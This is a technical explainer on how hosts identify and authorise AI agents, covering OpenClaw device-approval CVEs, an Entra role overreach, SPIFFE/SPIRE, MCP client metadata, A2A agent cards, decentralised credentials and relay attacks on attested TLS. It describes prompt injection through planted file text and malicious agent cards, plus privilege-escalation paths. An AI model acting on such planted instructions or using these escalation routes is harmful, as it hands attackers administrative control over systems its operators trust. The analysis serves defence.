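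An AI agent with a command line is in the same position as Check Point's ordinary user. If Calder's agent had such an account on a Langflow server at Halden, a planted instruction in a file it read could lead it to run the command and create an administrator account that nobody at Calder wanted. A host that runs agents' code therefore has to keep that code away from the host's keys, database and administrative commands, or else treat every such agent as an administrator when deciding whether to let it in.

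### The approval rule

After the first administrator exists, others get access by approval. The host needs to limit what each approver can give away:

G ⊆ S ∩ H ∩ P

As in the acceptance rule, S is the set of scopes the client requests and G is the set the approver grants. H is the set the approver holds, and P is the set the host's policy allows for this kind of client. G must be a subset of each of S, H and P, but the approver doesn't have to grant every scope that is in all three.

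Suppose Joel Petrie, Halden's night technician, can read logs and approve devices but can't change the configuration. Halden's policy allows contractors only read and write access. Calder's agent asks for `operator.admin`, which in OpenClaw includes every other operator scope, so the request counts as S = {read, write, pairing, admin}.

| Approver | H, what the approver holds | P, what policy allows | Most the approver can grant |
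| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrie | {read, pairing} | {read, write} | {read} |
| Amsel | {read, write, pairing, admin} | {read, write} | {read, write} |
| Petrie, after Amsel widens the policy for this job | {read, pairing} | {read, write, pairing, admin} | {read, pairing} |
| Amsel, after the same change | {read, write, pairing, admin} | {read, write, pairing, admin} | {read, write, pairing, admin} |

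The policy limits even Amsel. As an administrator, she can change it, but she has to do so deliberately, and the change can leave a record of its own. That gives some protection against approving a request by reflex.

In the third row, if the host trimmed the request to the permitted maximum, Calder's agent would be able to manage devices, which it never asked for by name. Rejecting the whole request is safer because the agent then has to ask again for what it needs, and the log records that it first asked for more.

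If a host always applies the rule, an account can get admin scope only from an existing administrator, in a chain that goes back to the first one. No number of approvals by people like Petrie would create an administrator. However, one approval that breaks the rule is enough to create one, and the new administrator can then approve others without breaking the rule.

### Approvals that exceeded the approver's rights

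OpenClaw broke the rule in the function that approves new devices. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026), a client with `operator.pairing` could approve a device for more scopes than the client itself had. On a gateway older than version 2026.3.22, Petrie could have generated a new key on his laptop, connected with it, asked for `operator.admin` and approved his own request. From there an attacker could run code on the connected machines. According to the developers' account, reproduced in Averlon's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq*, they fixed this by passing the approver's scopes into the approval function, which now rejects any request that goes beyond them.

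The repair missed a second way for OpenClaw users to approve devices, the chat command `/pair approve`, which a separate plugin handles. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026), the plugin called the approval function without passing on the caller's scopes, so someone with pairing rights could again approve an administrator. The title of GitLab's *GHSA-hc5h-pmr3-3497* (2026) describes this problem as having "reopened" the earlier one. GitHub published its advisory on the first flaw on 26 March, according to OSV's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq* (2026), and the record of the second followed on 31 March. Version 2026.3.28 fixed the second flaw.

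OpenClaw's creator explained the cause in kykeonaut's *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*, a thread on the forum Hacker News (unrelated to the news site The Hacker News). When a caller didn't supply its scopes, the approval function skipped the comparison. In terms of the rule, it treated a missing H as the full set of scopes, when it should have treated it as the empty set. With an empty set, `/pair approve` would have stopped working for everyone after the first repair, and the developers would probably have noticed within hours.

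OpenClaw approves nodes, such as phones, through separate code, which had related faults. NVD's *CVE-2026-33577* describes the same missing comparison there, also fixed in version 2026.3.28. Until version 2026.4.8, the node approval function also accepted `operator.write` where it should have required `operator.pairing`, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42426*. With that fault, Calder's agent could have used ordinary write access to approve a node that runs commands.

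### Severity and practical risk

Published severity scores for the two device-approval flaws vary considerably on CVSS, the standard ten-point scale. VulDB's *OpenClaw up to 2026.3.27 authorization* lists its own score for the second flaw beside a much higher one from VulnCheck, the company that assigned both CVE numbers.

| Flaw | Scorer | CVSS version | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-35639 | VulnCheck | 4.0 | 8.7 |
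| CVE-2026-35639 | GitHub | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| CVE-2026-33579 | VulnCheck | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| CVE-2026-33579 | VulnCheck | 3 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-33579 | GitLab | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-33579 | VulDB | 3 | 6.3 |

VulnCheck and GitHub agree on everything about the first flaw except whether the damage spreads beyond OpenClaw to other systems. GitHub assumes it does, which is the better assumption for a gateway that can run commands on other machines. A score of 9.8 on version 3 of the scale usually means the attacker needs no prior access, while GitLab gave a score of 8.8 because it assumed the attacker has a low-privilege account.

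The main disagreement about practical risk is also over how much access an attacker needs. OpenClaw's creator called the practical risk of the second flaw "very low", especially for someone using OpenClaw as a personal assistant. An attacker already needed access to the gateway and permission to send commands, and the default settings for Telegram, a messaging app, block messages from strangers. Others were far more alarmed. *The OpenClaw pair approve Vulnerability Explained*, by the security vendor Edera, describes a flaw that lets an attacker completely take over a misconfigured installation. A post on DEV Community tells organisations that ran affected versions to assume they were compromised and carry out a forensic investigation.

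Commenters in the Hacker News thread pointed out that the need for prior access doesn't stop an attacker on a gateway without authentication. One of them, rybosome, quoted a claim that 63 percent of exposed gateways had no authentication, and others repeated a total of 135,000 exposed gateways. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports a scan that found tens of thousands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the count as 40,214 and still rising, so 135,000 may be a later count. It also reports that 63 percent of the observed deployments were vulnerable. The forum's 63 percent may be a misreading of that figure, since "vulnerable" covers many faults besides missing authentication.

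GCVE's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) includes a 25 May forecast from EPSS, a model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate was 0.018 percent, or about one in 5,600.

The creator's assessment is convincing for a gateway with one user and a strong token, since anyone who could exploit the flaw there would already control the agent. It is much less convincing for Halden, where a technician and a contractor share a gateway with different rights. Updating alone is not enough there, though assuming compromise without any sign of it would be excessive. The corrected check applies to new approvals, so an administrator device that Petrie approved before the update would presumably remain one. Amsel should check the device list and remove any device with admin scope that she can't account for, which takes minutes.

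### Setup codes from people who could not approve

A setup code amounts to an approval given in advance, so issuing one should require at least the right to approve devices. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of the advisory on CVE-2026-32905, describes a plugin flaw (severity 8.3) that let people issue codes without that right. Anyone allowed to send the agent ordinary chat commands, for example in a company's Slack channel, could use `/pair` to create a code and then enrol a device, which kept its credentials until somebody removed the device.

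Only senders who already had permission to use the agent through the chat channel could exploit this flaw. But organisations often put an agent in a shared channel so that many people can ask it questions, and few would expect this to let all of them enrol devices. Under the approval rule, H was empty for such a sender, so the rule permitted no grant. Version 2026.5.4 fixes the flaw. If the version number reflects its release date, the fix was available about two months before 2 July, the date on GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026).

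### A role for managing agents in Microsoft Entra

The approval rule also has to cover which accounts or machines a permission applies to. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, gives AI agents their own identities, and Microsoft created a role called Agent ID Administrator to manage them. The role was supposed to cover only objects related to agents.

*Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, a report by the identity security company Silverfort, shows that Entra's Agent ID Administrator role gave control over much more than agents. Applications in Entra log in through objects called service principals, and the owner of a service principal can add a password or certificate to it. Silverfort's researchers gave a test user only the Agent ID Administrator role. The user made itself the owner of a service principal unrelated to agents, added a credential and logged in as that application. The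 application had the Global Administrator role, so the test user gained control of the organisation's directory.

Silverfort thinks this happened because Microsoft built agent identities on top of service principals. A permission to change the owners of agent identities could apply to every service principal if the check didn't distinguish agent identities from other service principals. The same attempt failed on application objects, which hold an application's definition.

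The role should have let its holders change the owners of agent identities only, but Entra let them change the owners of any service principal. An administrator who assigned the role to a colleague could therefore appear to follow the approval rule while giving that colleague a way to gain any application's rights. This mistake was easier to make because Entra's interface didn't mark the role as privileged, although the documentation did.

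Silverfort found that few organisations used the role. But about 99 percent of the customer environments it examined had at least one privileged service principal, and just over half used agent identities. Silverfort reported the flaw to Microsoft on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out a fix on 9 April. The Hacker News (2026) gives the same date and reports that Entra now blocks the role from assigning owners to service principals that don't belong to agents.

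## Who vouches for an agent's identity

An approver who grants only rights she holds can still grant them to the wrong party. When Amsel opens a pending request, she sees a public key and a name that the client chose for itself. The key is of little use to her until someone she trusts links it to Calder. That link can come from the platform the agent runs on, the owner of a domain name, or an organisation that signs credentials for agents.

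### The platform: SPIFFE and SPIRE

Companies that run many programs on many machines need to tell the programs apart without storing a password in each one. SPIFFE, a standard older than today's AI agents, gives a running program (a "workload") a name made up of the operator's trust domain and a path, such as `calder.example/maintenance-agent`. The program receives the name in a short-lived certificate.

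SPIRE, the reference implementation, consists of a central server that signs certificates and a small program on each machine that distributes them. SPIRE calls the small program an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI, so "daemon" is a clearer name for it. Suppose Calder runs its maintenance agent in a container on a server rented from Amazon. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how the agent would get its certificate:

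1. A Calder administrator creates a registration entry on the SPIRE server. It contains the agent's name, the machine or group of machines that may run it, and one or more selectors, which are properties the process must have. A selector can be the user ID the process runs under, its service account in Kubernetes (a system for managing containers), or the digest of its container image, a hash of the files the container started from.
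2. The daemon proves which machine it is on. On Amazon, it sends the server an identity document from the cloud platform, and the server checks the document with Amazon. Elsewhere, the proof can be a private key in a security chip or a join token that works once.
3. The server sends the daemon the entries for that machine and signs a certificate for each. The daemon stores them.
4. The maintenance agent asks the daemon for a certificate through a local socket, without presenting any credential. The daemon gets the caller's process ID from the operating system's kernel and uses it to look up the caller's properties.
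5. The daemon compares those properties with the entries and returns the certificate that matches.

The agent then connects to Halden using mutual TLS, in which each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the server does this. In the demonstration in Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), the certificates last one hour and renew automatically.

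The rule for issuing the certificate in entry e to process p is:

issue ⇔ parent(e) ∈ N and Sel(e) ⊆ D(p)

Here parent(e) is the machine or group named in the entry, and N is the set of names the server has given to the machine running p. Sel(e) is the set of selectors in the entry, and D(p) is the set of properties the daemon found. Each extra selector narrows the range of processes that can get the certificate.

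*Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) points out that the local socket is unauthenticated by design, so any process that can reach it may ask for a credential. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a rogue process still can't get another program's credential by claiming to be that program, because the daemon relies on the kernel's information about the caller. However, that protection depends on how well the selectors separate the two programs.

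| Process that asks for the agent's certificate | Entry requires user ID 1001 | Entry requires user ID 1001 and the image digest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calder's backup program, under another user ID | Refused | Refused |
| A different Calder program, also under user ID 1001 | Issued | Refused |
| A script that the maintenance agent started in its own container | Issued | Issued |
| An intruder with full control of the machine | Issued, after switching to user ID 1001 | Issued, after starting a process in the container |

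The script is the most important case for AI agents. If the agent runs a script because of the planted line in Halden's update log, the script runs under the agent's user ID and in its container, so the daemon gives it a genuine certificate. A selector for the program's file path might exclude the script, but the model could still misuse the certificate through the agent's own program.

A SPIFFE name usually identifies a deployment, not a single instance. In an example in SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, every process with a certain group ID, on any machine in a group of web servers, gets the same name. The daemon also returns a stored certificate, so two instances on one machine that match the same entry receive the same certificate and private key. If one of them deletes the wrong account at Halden, no one can tell from the certificate which one did it. Calder could register each instance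 separately, but Red Hat notes that SPIRE is meant for long-lived programs that register when someone deploys them.

The certificate also stays the same when the agent moves between conversations. *aiAuthZ* points out that existing schemes don't attach an identity to each individual tool call. They attach it to something broader, such as a session or the workload as a whole. Red Hat's demonstration therefore uses a certificate to identify the calling service and a separate signed token to identify the agent and the user it acts for. A thief who copies the token still can't get past mutual TLS, and a compromised service can't forge a token. The agent's name gives it no permissions, so a new agent called `summarizer-everything` would have no access to documents until somebody added it to the access policy.

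Halden can verify Calder's certificates only if it has installed the root certificates of Calder's trust domain, an arrangement called federation. A valid certificate then shows that a process matching one of Calder's entries obtained it on a machine Calder had approved. Halden has to trust Calder's SPIRE server, the people who write its entries, the cloud provider and the machine's operating system.

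### A domain name: client metadata documents

Many hosts have no such arrangement with the agents that contact them. In these cases, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data, used to rely on dynamic client registration. A client sent its name and details to the host's login service, which returned an identifier without anyone vouching for that information.

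Open registration lets an attacker create as many clients as it likes. It could register 5,000 under the name "Calder maintenance agent", leaving Amsel to search for the real one. It could also get around per-client limits. If each client is limited to ten password guesses a minute, one client would need about a week to try every word in a 100,000-word dictionary, but 5,000 clients could do it in two minutes.

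Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists dynamic registration as deprecated in the July 2026 revision, with at least twelve months before removal. Client ID metadata documents replace it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client should use credentials that it registered with the host in advance, if it has any. Otherwise it should use a metadata document, or dynamic registration if the host doesn't support those documents.

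With a metadata document, the client's identifier is a web address. Calder would publish a small file at an address such as `calder.example/agent.json`, containing the agent's name, the identifier itself and the redirect addresses to which a login service may send the result of an approval. Suppose Halden offers its maintenance tools through MCP:

1. The agent sends Amsel's browser to Halden's login service and gives the file's address as its identifier.
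2. Amsel logs in. The login service fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside it matches the address exactly and that the requested redirect address is on the list.
3. Amsel sees the agent's name and approves the request.
4. The login service sends a one-time code to the redirect address, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token.

The file is public, so an impostor can also give its address as an identifier. If the listed redirect address is on Calder's own website, the code goes to Calder instead of the impostor. A program on a user's computer usually receives the code at localhost, where any other program on that computer could be listening. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that metadata documents can't prevent impersonation at localhost by themselves. It recommends extra warnings when a client lists only localhost addresses,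 as the specification's sample document does. The sample also sets client authentication to "none".

Calder can close this gap by publishing a public key. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the draft standard behind the mechanism, forbids shared secrets in the file because anyone can read it, but allows public keys. If the agent signs its token request with the matching private key, Halden learns that whoever controls `calder.example` published the caller's public key. Amsel can compare the domain with the one in Calder's contract, which is far easier than checking an unfamiliar key. Because the method depends on a stable website, it doesn't suit a program that somebody is still developing on a laptop.

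An attacker can also register a similar domain name and publish a file that passes every check. One domain can hold thousands of such files at almost no cost, so hosts have to count attempts and set limits by domain, not by client identifier. Parecki and Smith recommend showing the domain to the person who approves the request. They suggest extra warnings for recently registered domains, or for the first 100 users who approve a new client. They also expect companies to register particular addresses in advance and refuse unknown clients, which is the approach that suits Halden.

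Fetching the file creates a risk for the host, because a stranger chooses the address. An attacker could give an address inside Halden's own network and make the login service contact a machine that outsiders can't reach. Parecki and Smith require the service to reject addresses that resolve to reserved network ranges, and they recommend limiting the file to five kilobytes.

### Agent cards, signed and unsigned

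The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, also relies on domain names, but uses them to describe agents that accept work. An operator publishes an agent card at a fixed path on its domain, listing the agent's name, skills, network address and accepted login methods. Suppose Amsel asks Halden's own AI agent to find a maintenance contractor. The agent fetches Calder's card, sends the job to the address on it and provides a temporary credential for the server. An attacker who can replace the card with one listing their own address would receive the job and the credential without having to ask Halden for access.

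A forged card can be a copy of Calder's with only the network address changed. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide from the foundation that hosts the protocol, explains how signatures reveal such a change. The publisher converts the card to a standard form with a fixed order and spacing, then signs it. The reader repeats the conversion and checks the signature, which fails if the address has changed. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, documentation for a framework that supports A2A, signing and verification are optional and independent of each other. If Halden's agent accepts unsigned cards, the forger can leave the signature out.

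Halden's agent also needs to know in advance which keys or domains belong to Calder. A card's signature can include the address of the key that verifies it. If the agent fetches whatever key the card points to, a forger can sign the card with its own key and provide the matching address. Ghumare similarly notes that the specification treats a signature's validity and the decision to trust its signer as separate matters.

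A properly signed card can still be misleading. The language model reading a card processes its descriptions as text, so the card can include instructions to choose its agent over all others, or exaggerated claims that have the same effect. A2A has no standard registry that would remove such cards. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of attacks on agents, lists lookalike agents that register to attract other agents' tasks.

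In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. They also tested a filter for malicious cards that checks the card's format, looks for suspicious wording and then has a language model judge the meaning. When they inserted attacks into copies of real cards, the filter with the best judge caught 97.0 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of harmless cards. On a separate set of invented cards, detection ranged from 25.8 to 92.3 percent across nine models.

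A 3 percent miss rate is low for a single card, but an attacker can publish many. If each forged card had an independent 3 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one through with 23 cards and about a 95 percent chance with 100. Near-identical cards would tend to pass or fail together, so the attacker would have to vary them. A filter like this is useful for reducing the number of bad cards, but passing it isn't enough to justify giving an agent administrative access. For that, Halden should restrict its agent to a list of contractors that a person has approved.

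### Decentralised identifiers and credentials

Certificates and domain names depend on organisations that keep central records, whereas a decentralised identifier (DID) needs no central registrar. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that the agent's owner creates the identifier from a public key, and that the identifier leads to a document listing the agent's keys and contact points. A shared registry, often a blockchain, stores these documents.

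Halden learns no more from a DID alone than from a newly made key. To vouch for the identifier's holder, an issuer signs a statement about them, called a verifiable credential. Calder could issue each new instance a credential stating that the holder of the instance's key is Calder's maintenance agent until midnight. The instance would present the credential and sign Halden's fresh random number. Halden would verify both signatures and check that Calder had not revoked the credential.

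Halden could then tell instances apart without registering each one in advance. But it would still have to get Calder's signing key from a source it trusts, such as the contract or the website. It would have to do this once for each operator instead of once for each agent. A company's own certificate authority could do the same job, so the main advantage of the decentralised form is that organisations with no common authority can use one format.

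Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can create valid decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and copy models at negligible cost, so a swarm of thousands of fake agents would pass any check that required only a valid DID. Their ABCD framework combines a fingerprint of the model's software (A), measurements of the agent's behaviour over time (B), a DID (C), and a signed delegation that ties the agent's actions to a responsible person (D).

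An earlier framework by Huang and colleagues put a hash of the model in the identity document and relied on a trusted issuer to confirm it. Ramil and colleagues object that an attacker who takes over the issuer could have it approve a different model. They designed their behaviour check partly in response to that framework. The host would compare the agent's measured performance with that of the declared model, which doesn't depend on the issuer. They prove that this detects a swap, given their assumptions.

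The behaviour check would help Halden little on a first connection or after an agent has obeyed a planted instruction, which is when Halden needs it most. A first connection has no earlier behaviour to measure. The compromised agent could behave normally except when it created the unwanted administrator, and it would still be running the declared model. Ramil and colleagues also leave out trusted hardware so that their framework works on ordinary machines, which makes the model's fingerprint harder to verify because the host has no independent measurement of what is running. The delegation (D) is more useful to Halden because it names somebody who answers for the agent.

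### When the voucher is compromised

| Voucher | What Halden learns | Whom Halden must trust | What an attacker who takes over the voucher can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIRE | A process that matches Calder's entry got the certificate | Calder's SPIRE server and its administrators, the cloud provider, the operating system | Issue a certificate for any name in Calder's trust domain |
| Metadata document with a public key | The caller holds a key that the domain's owner published | The domain registrar and Calder's web host | Publish a new key under Calder's name |
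| Signed agent card | The card has not changed since the key's holder signed it | The source of the verifying key | Sign a card that sends work elsewhere |
| DID with a credential | Calder's signing key vouches for this agent's key | Calder's signing key and the source Halden got it from | Issue credentials to any number of fake agents |

In every row the false evidence passes verification, so Halden can't detect the attack by checking signatures more carefully. The rows differ in how far the damage spreads and how Halden can recover.

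SPIRE limits the damage fairly well when an intruder takes over a single machine. The SPIRE server gives each daemon only the entries for its own machine, so an intruder who controls Calder's backup server can't get the maintenance agent's certificate unless that agent is also allowed to run there. If the intruder steals the SPIRE server's signing key, Halden has to stop trusting Calder's root certificates, which also cuts off Calder's genuine programs until new root certificates arrive.

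With a metadata document, Halden may notice that the published key has changed. The host can then revoke the client's tokens or ask the user for approval again, but Parecki and Smith leave the choice to the host because operators also change keys as routine good practice. If a client has administrative access, Halden should suspend that access after any key change until Amsel has telephoned Calder. A false alarm would take a few minutes of her time.

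Stolen credential-signing keys are harder to deal with because the issuer normally handles revocation. Halden's best protection is to limit the authority it gives any voucher. If Calder's credential establishes only the agent's identity and Amsel decides what the agent may do, an attacker with a forged credential still needs Amsel's approval. But the attacker would get administrative access if Halden's policy automatically granted it to anything Calder vouched for.

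### Existing standards or new infrastructure

Others besides NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo want to build on existing standards. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends SPIFFE for agents inside companies. AIMS, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, combines SPIFFE with OAuth and a related set of IETF proposals for identifying workloads. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, already runs this combination in production, and *AIP* (2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix as users of SPIFFE.

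*AIP* proposes a new protocol that would let hosts verify delegation across both MCP and A2A, though it concedes that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for fixed programs inside one company's systems. It objects that SPIRE needs its own servers and that a SPIFFE certificate used for an MCP tool call has no link to the same agent's A2A card. It adds that an IETF proposal for binding an agent's identity to its owner's covers only two parties, not a longer chain of agents. The OpenID Foundation's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, that SPIRE can vouch for a program only where somebody knows and controls the machines it runs on.

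Supporters of existing standards have unfinished work too. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the method for logging in to OAuth services with SPIFFE certificates was still a draft in November 2026. So was the client metadata document, even though it is the preferred option in MCP. In April, Otsuka and colleagues found that the security considerations section of the AIMS draft contained only the words "TODO Security".

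The two sides largely address different situations. Ramil and colleagues consider markets where agents trade with strangers and share no registrar, and they describe SPIFFE as complementary to their framework. Kurtz and Krawiecka start from companies that control their own machines, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet verify cryptographically who is accountable when agents delegate work through A2A. *Federating Trust Perimeters* proposes an intermediate approach that keeps SPIRE and adds shared governance between organisations through a distributed ledger.

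The case for extending existing standards is stronger for administrative access. New infrastructure would help most when the two parties have never dealt with each other, and a host has little reason to make a stranger an administrator. Halden and Calder have a contract, so they can exchange root certificates or register Calder's domain in advance.

Delegation remains a problem even between organisations that know each other. If Calder's agent passes the account clean-up to a subcontractor's agent, the Halden server receives only the subcontractor's certificate and can't trace the job back to Amsel. Until a standard makes such tracing possible, Halden can refuse the subcontractor and require Calder's own agent to make the change.

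## Proving which software and model is running

Even if Halden insists that Calder's own agent make the change, it still depends on Calder's computers to identify that agent correctly. SPIRE's daemon relies on the operating system's kernel to identify the calling program, so an intruder who controls the kernel can get a genuine certificate for their own program. Attestation is signed evidence about what software is running and where, produced by something other than that software. Remote attestation moves the check from the kernel into hardware, where a chip measures the software and signs the result for a distant host to verify.

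### From measurement to credential

Much server attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor encrypts and closes to all other software, including the administrator's. Intel sells versions called SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one called SEV-SNP. The industry calls the use of TEEs confidential computing.

Suppose Calder's agent runs in a TEE on a rented server, and Halden wants proof of that before enrolling the agent's key. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025), in *Separate but Together*, describe the general method, which here would run as follows:

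1. As the agent starts, the processor hashes the software it loads into the TEE. The hash is the measurement, and changing one byte of the software changes it.
2. The hardware holds a private attestation key, and the manufacturer has issued a certificate for its public half.
3. The Halden server sends a fresh nonce.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and any other short value that the agent asks it to include.
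5. The server checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurement with the values it expects from Calder.
6. If everything matches, the server enrols the agent's key or issues a short-lived token.

A key service on Calder's side can also make the comparison. Ganesan (2026) proposes this for cloud agents in *Agent Authenticator*, as part of a design that gives agents an equivalent of passkeys, the hardware-held login keys that people use. The service releases an agent's keys only after the measurement matches, so an altered copy starts with no credentials. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

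Each update to the agent changes the measurement, so Calder has to send Halden a new expected value with every release. If Amsel adds each value without examining the code, a matching report shows her only that the agent is the version Calder named, not that the version is safe. If Calder publishes its source code and a build process that always produces identical files, Halden can at least compute the value itself.

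### Chips that hold keys and environments that isolate code

Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that generates private keys and signs with them without releasing them. A TPM can also record what software the machine loaded at start-up and sign that record. But it doesn't isolate the running software, so an administrator can alter the agent in memory after start-up without changing the TPM's record.

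| Where the agent's private key is | Malware running under the agent's account | Administrator of the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A file on disk | Can copy the key | Can copy the key |
| A TPM | Can't copy the key, but may be able to have the TPM sign | Can't copy the key, but can alter the agent and have the TPM sign |
| A TEE that also contains the agent | If it gets into the TEE, can use the key and perhaps copy it | Can't read the key or the agent's memory by software means |

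Protecting keys against copying is useful on its own. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a software development tool, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, where any local program could read the keys and tokens on disk. If an agent's key were in a TPM, malware could still misuse it while on the machine, but the thief could not copy the key to another machine. Ganesan's design adds a separate daemon that uses the hardware key only for programs it launched. He acknowledges that this check is weaker where the operating system can't reliably trace a program's origin.

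He ranks keys in a TEE that also isolates the agent highest, then keys in a TPM, then keys in ordinary software, so that a host can set a minimum level in its policy. This ranking suits a threat from the machine's administrator. If the threat is a bug in the agent's own program, a TPM may protect the key better, because software inside the TEE usually generates the key and keeps it in memory that the program can read.

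### Tying the report to the agent's key

A genuine report is useful to Halden only if it describes the party at the other end of the connection. The agent therefore asks the hardware to include this value in the report:

d = H(pk ‖ n)

Here H is a hash function, pk is the agent's public key, n is Halden's nonce, and ‖ means that the agent joins the two before hashing them. The server then applies this rule:

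accept ⇔ the report's signature is valid and M ∈ R and d = H(pk ‖ n₀) and Verify(pk, m, σ) = 1

M is the measurement, R is the set of expected measurements, and n₀ is the nonce the server has just sent. The last condition is the signature check from enrolment, in which the agent signs the message m with its own key.

Suppose the Halden server checks everything except d, looking only for its nonce somewhere in the report. An impostor with an ordinary computer and no TEE could then get in by relaying a report from Calder's real agent:

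1. The impostor connects to Halden under Calder's name and presents its own public key.
2. Halden sends a nonce.
3. The impostor connects to Calder's real agent and asks it for a report containing that nonce. The agent complies, because answering such requests is a normal part of attestation.
4. The impostor forwards the report to Halden.

The report comes from genuine hardware, contains the expected measurement and is seconds old. The impostor can also sign m, because the key it presented is its own. Halden enrols the impostor's key as belonging to a verified copy of Calder's software.

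With the hash in place, the real agent's report contains H(Calder's key ‖ n₀), while Halden computes H(impostor's key ‖ n₀), and the two don't match. The impostor could make them match by presenting Calder's public key instead, but it couldn't produce the signature.

Cocos AI, which runs AI workloads in TEEs, made this mistake in its support for AMD processors. Its software could accept reports in which the field for d was empty or missing. The company published an advisory in August 2026, with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10 according to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

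### Formal analyses of attested TLS

Most connections between agents and hosts use TLS, so engineers have tried to build attestation into it. Researchers analysed these designs in 2025 and 2026 and found several ways to separate an attestation report from the connection that carries it.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft. Both protocols send the attestation report where TLS normally sends a certificate, so the connecting party learns what software is at the other end but not who is running it. An attacker on the network can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. Halden faces an equivalent risk if Calder's maintenance program is publicly available, because an impostor could run an unmodified copy and pass attestation. Halden therefore needs Calder's certificate as well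 as the report, and both must describe the same party. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) makes the same point and proposes TLSLatch, which adds attestation for each session without changing existing applications or certificates.

A relay can also defeat the public-key hash if the attacker has stolen the matching private key. Weinhold and colleagues wanted attestation to survive such a theft, because the theft also defeats the certificate that attestation is meant to supplement. In their protocol, TLS+RA, the hardware signs a hash covering the handshake messages, the nonce and a secret that the two ends of a TLS connection compute anew for each session. No third party can compute this secret. An impostor relaying between Halden and Calder has a separate session with each, and the two sessions have different secrets. The check fails because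 Calder's hardware signs a hash covering one secret and Halden expects a hash covering the other.

| What the report contains, besides the measurement | Impostor presents an old report | Impostor relays a fresh report | Impostor relays a fresh report and has the agent's private key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The nonce | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
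| H(pk ‖ n) | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A hash covering the nonce and the session's shared secret | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues tested seven ways of tying a report to a TLS handshake, using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol while assuming that its encryption is unbreakable. The methods used the nonces, the server's public key, a value that TLS derives early in the handshake, and combinations of these. All seven allowed relay attacks, including the combination of nonce and public key, H(pk ‖ n). The flaw received the number CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5. The attack on H(pk ‖ n) requires the connection's private key, as the flaw's official title states, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can defeat this method without stealing the key.

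*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions about the environment, stealing that key would take a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues disagree because ordinary software inside the TEE generates the key, and that software can have bugs or use poor random numbers. They cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. An attestation report can show that the agent put a certain public key in it, but not that the matching private key was hard to guess or that only one party has it. Their argument is stronger for AI agents, whose programs read untrusted files and load many third-party components.

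The researchers first contacted an affected vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI published its advisory in March 2026, the vulnerable IETF draft was withdrawn in July, and in September another vendor, Privasys, switched to sending the report after the handshake. As of September, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered products from Edgeless Systems and Meta vulnerable. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the flaw lies in how these protocols tie reports to connections, and that confidential computing's hardware remains sound. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the formal analysis supports his distinction.

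A replacement draft, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* by Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), keeps attestation in the handshake and adds the option of repeating it later. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues object that the handshake attestation still omits the shared secret, and that it is needless complexity if the later report prevents relays. Four of the draft's five authors had published a way to include the secret a year earlier, in the TLS+RA paper they wrote with Sardar. Halden has good reason to prefer a report after the handshake, because it would want to repeat the check before granting administrative access anyway.

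The proofs cover connections in which the server attests itself to a client. In the Halden example, the agent is the client. TLS+RA supports attestation in either direction, but Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues make no claim about clients that attest, so Halden's engineers would have to analyse that case separately.

### Attacks on the hardware

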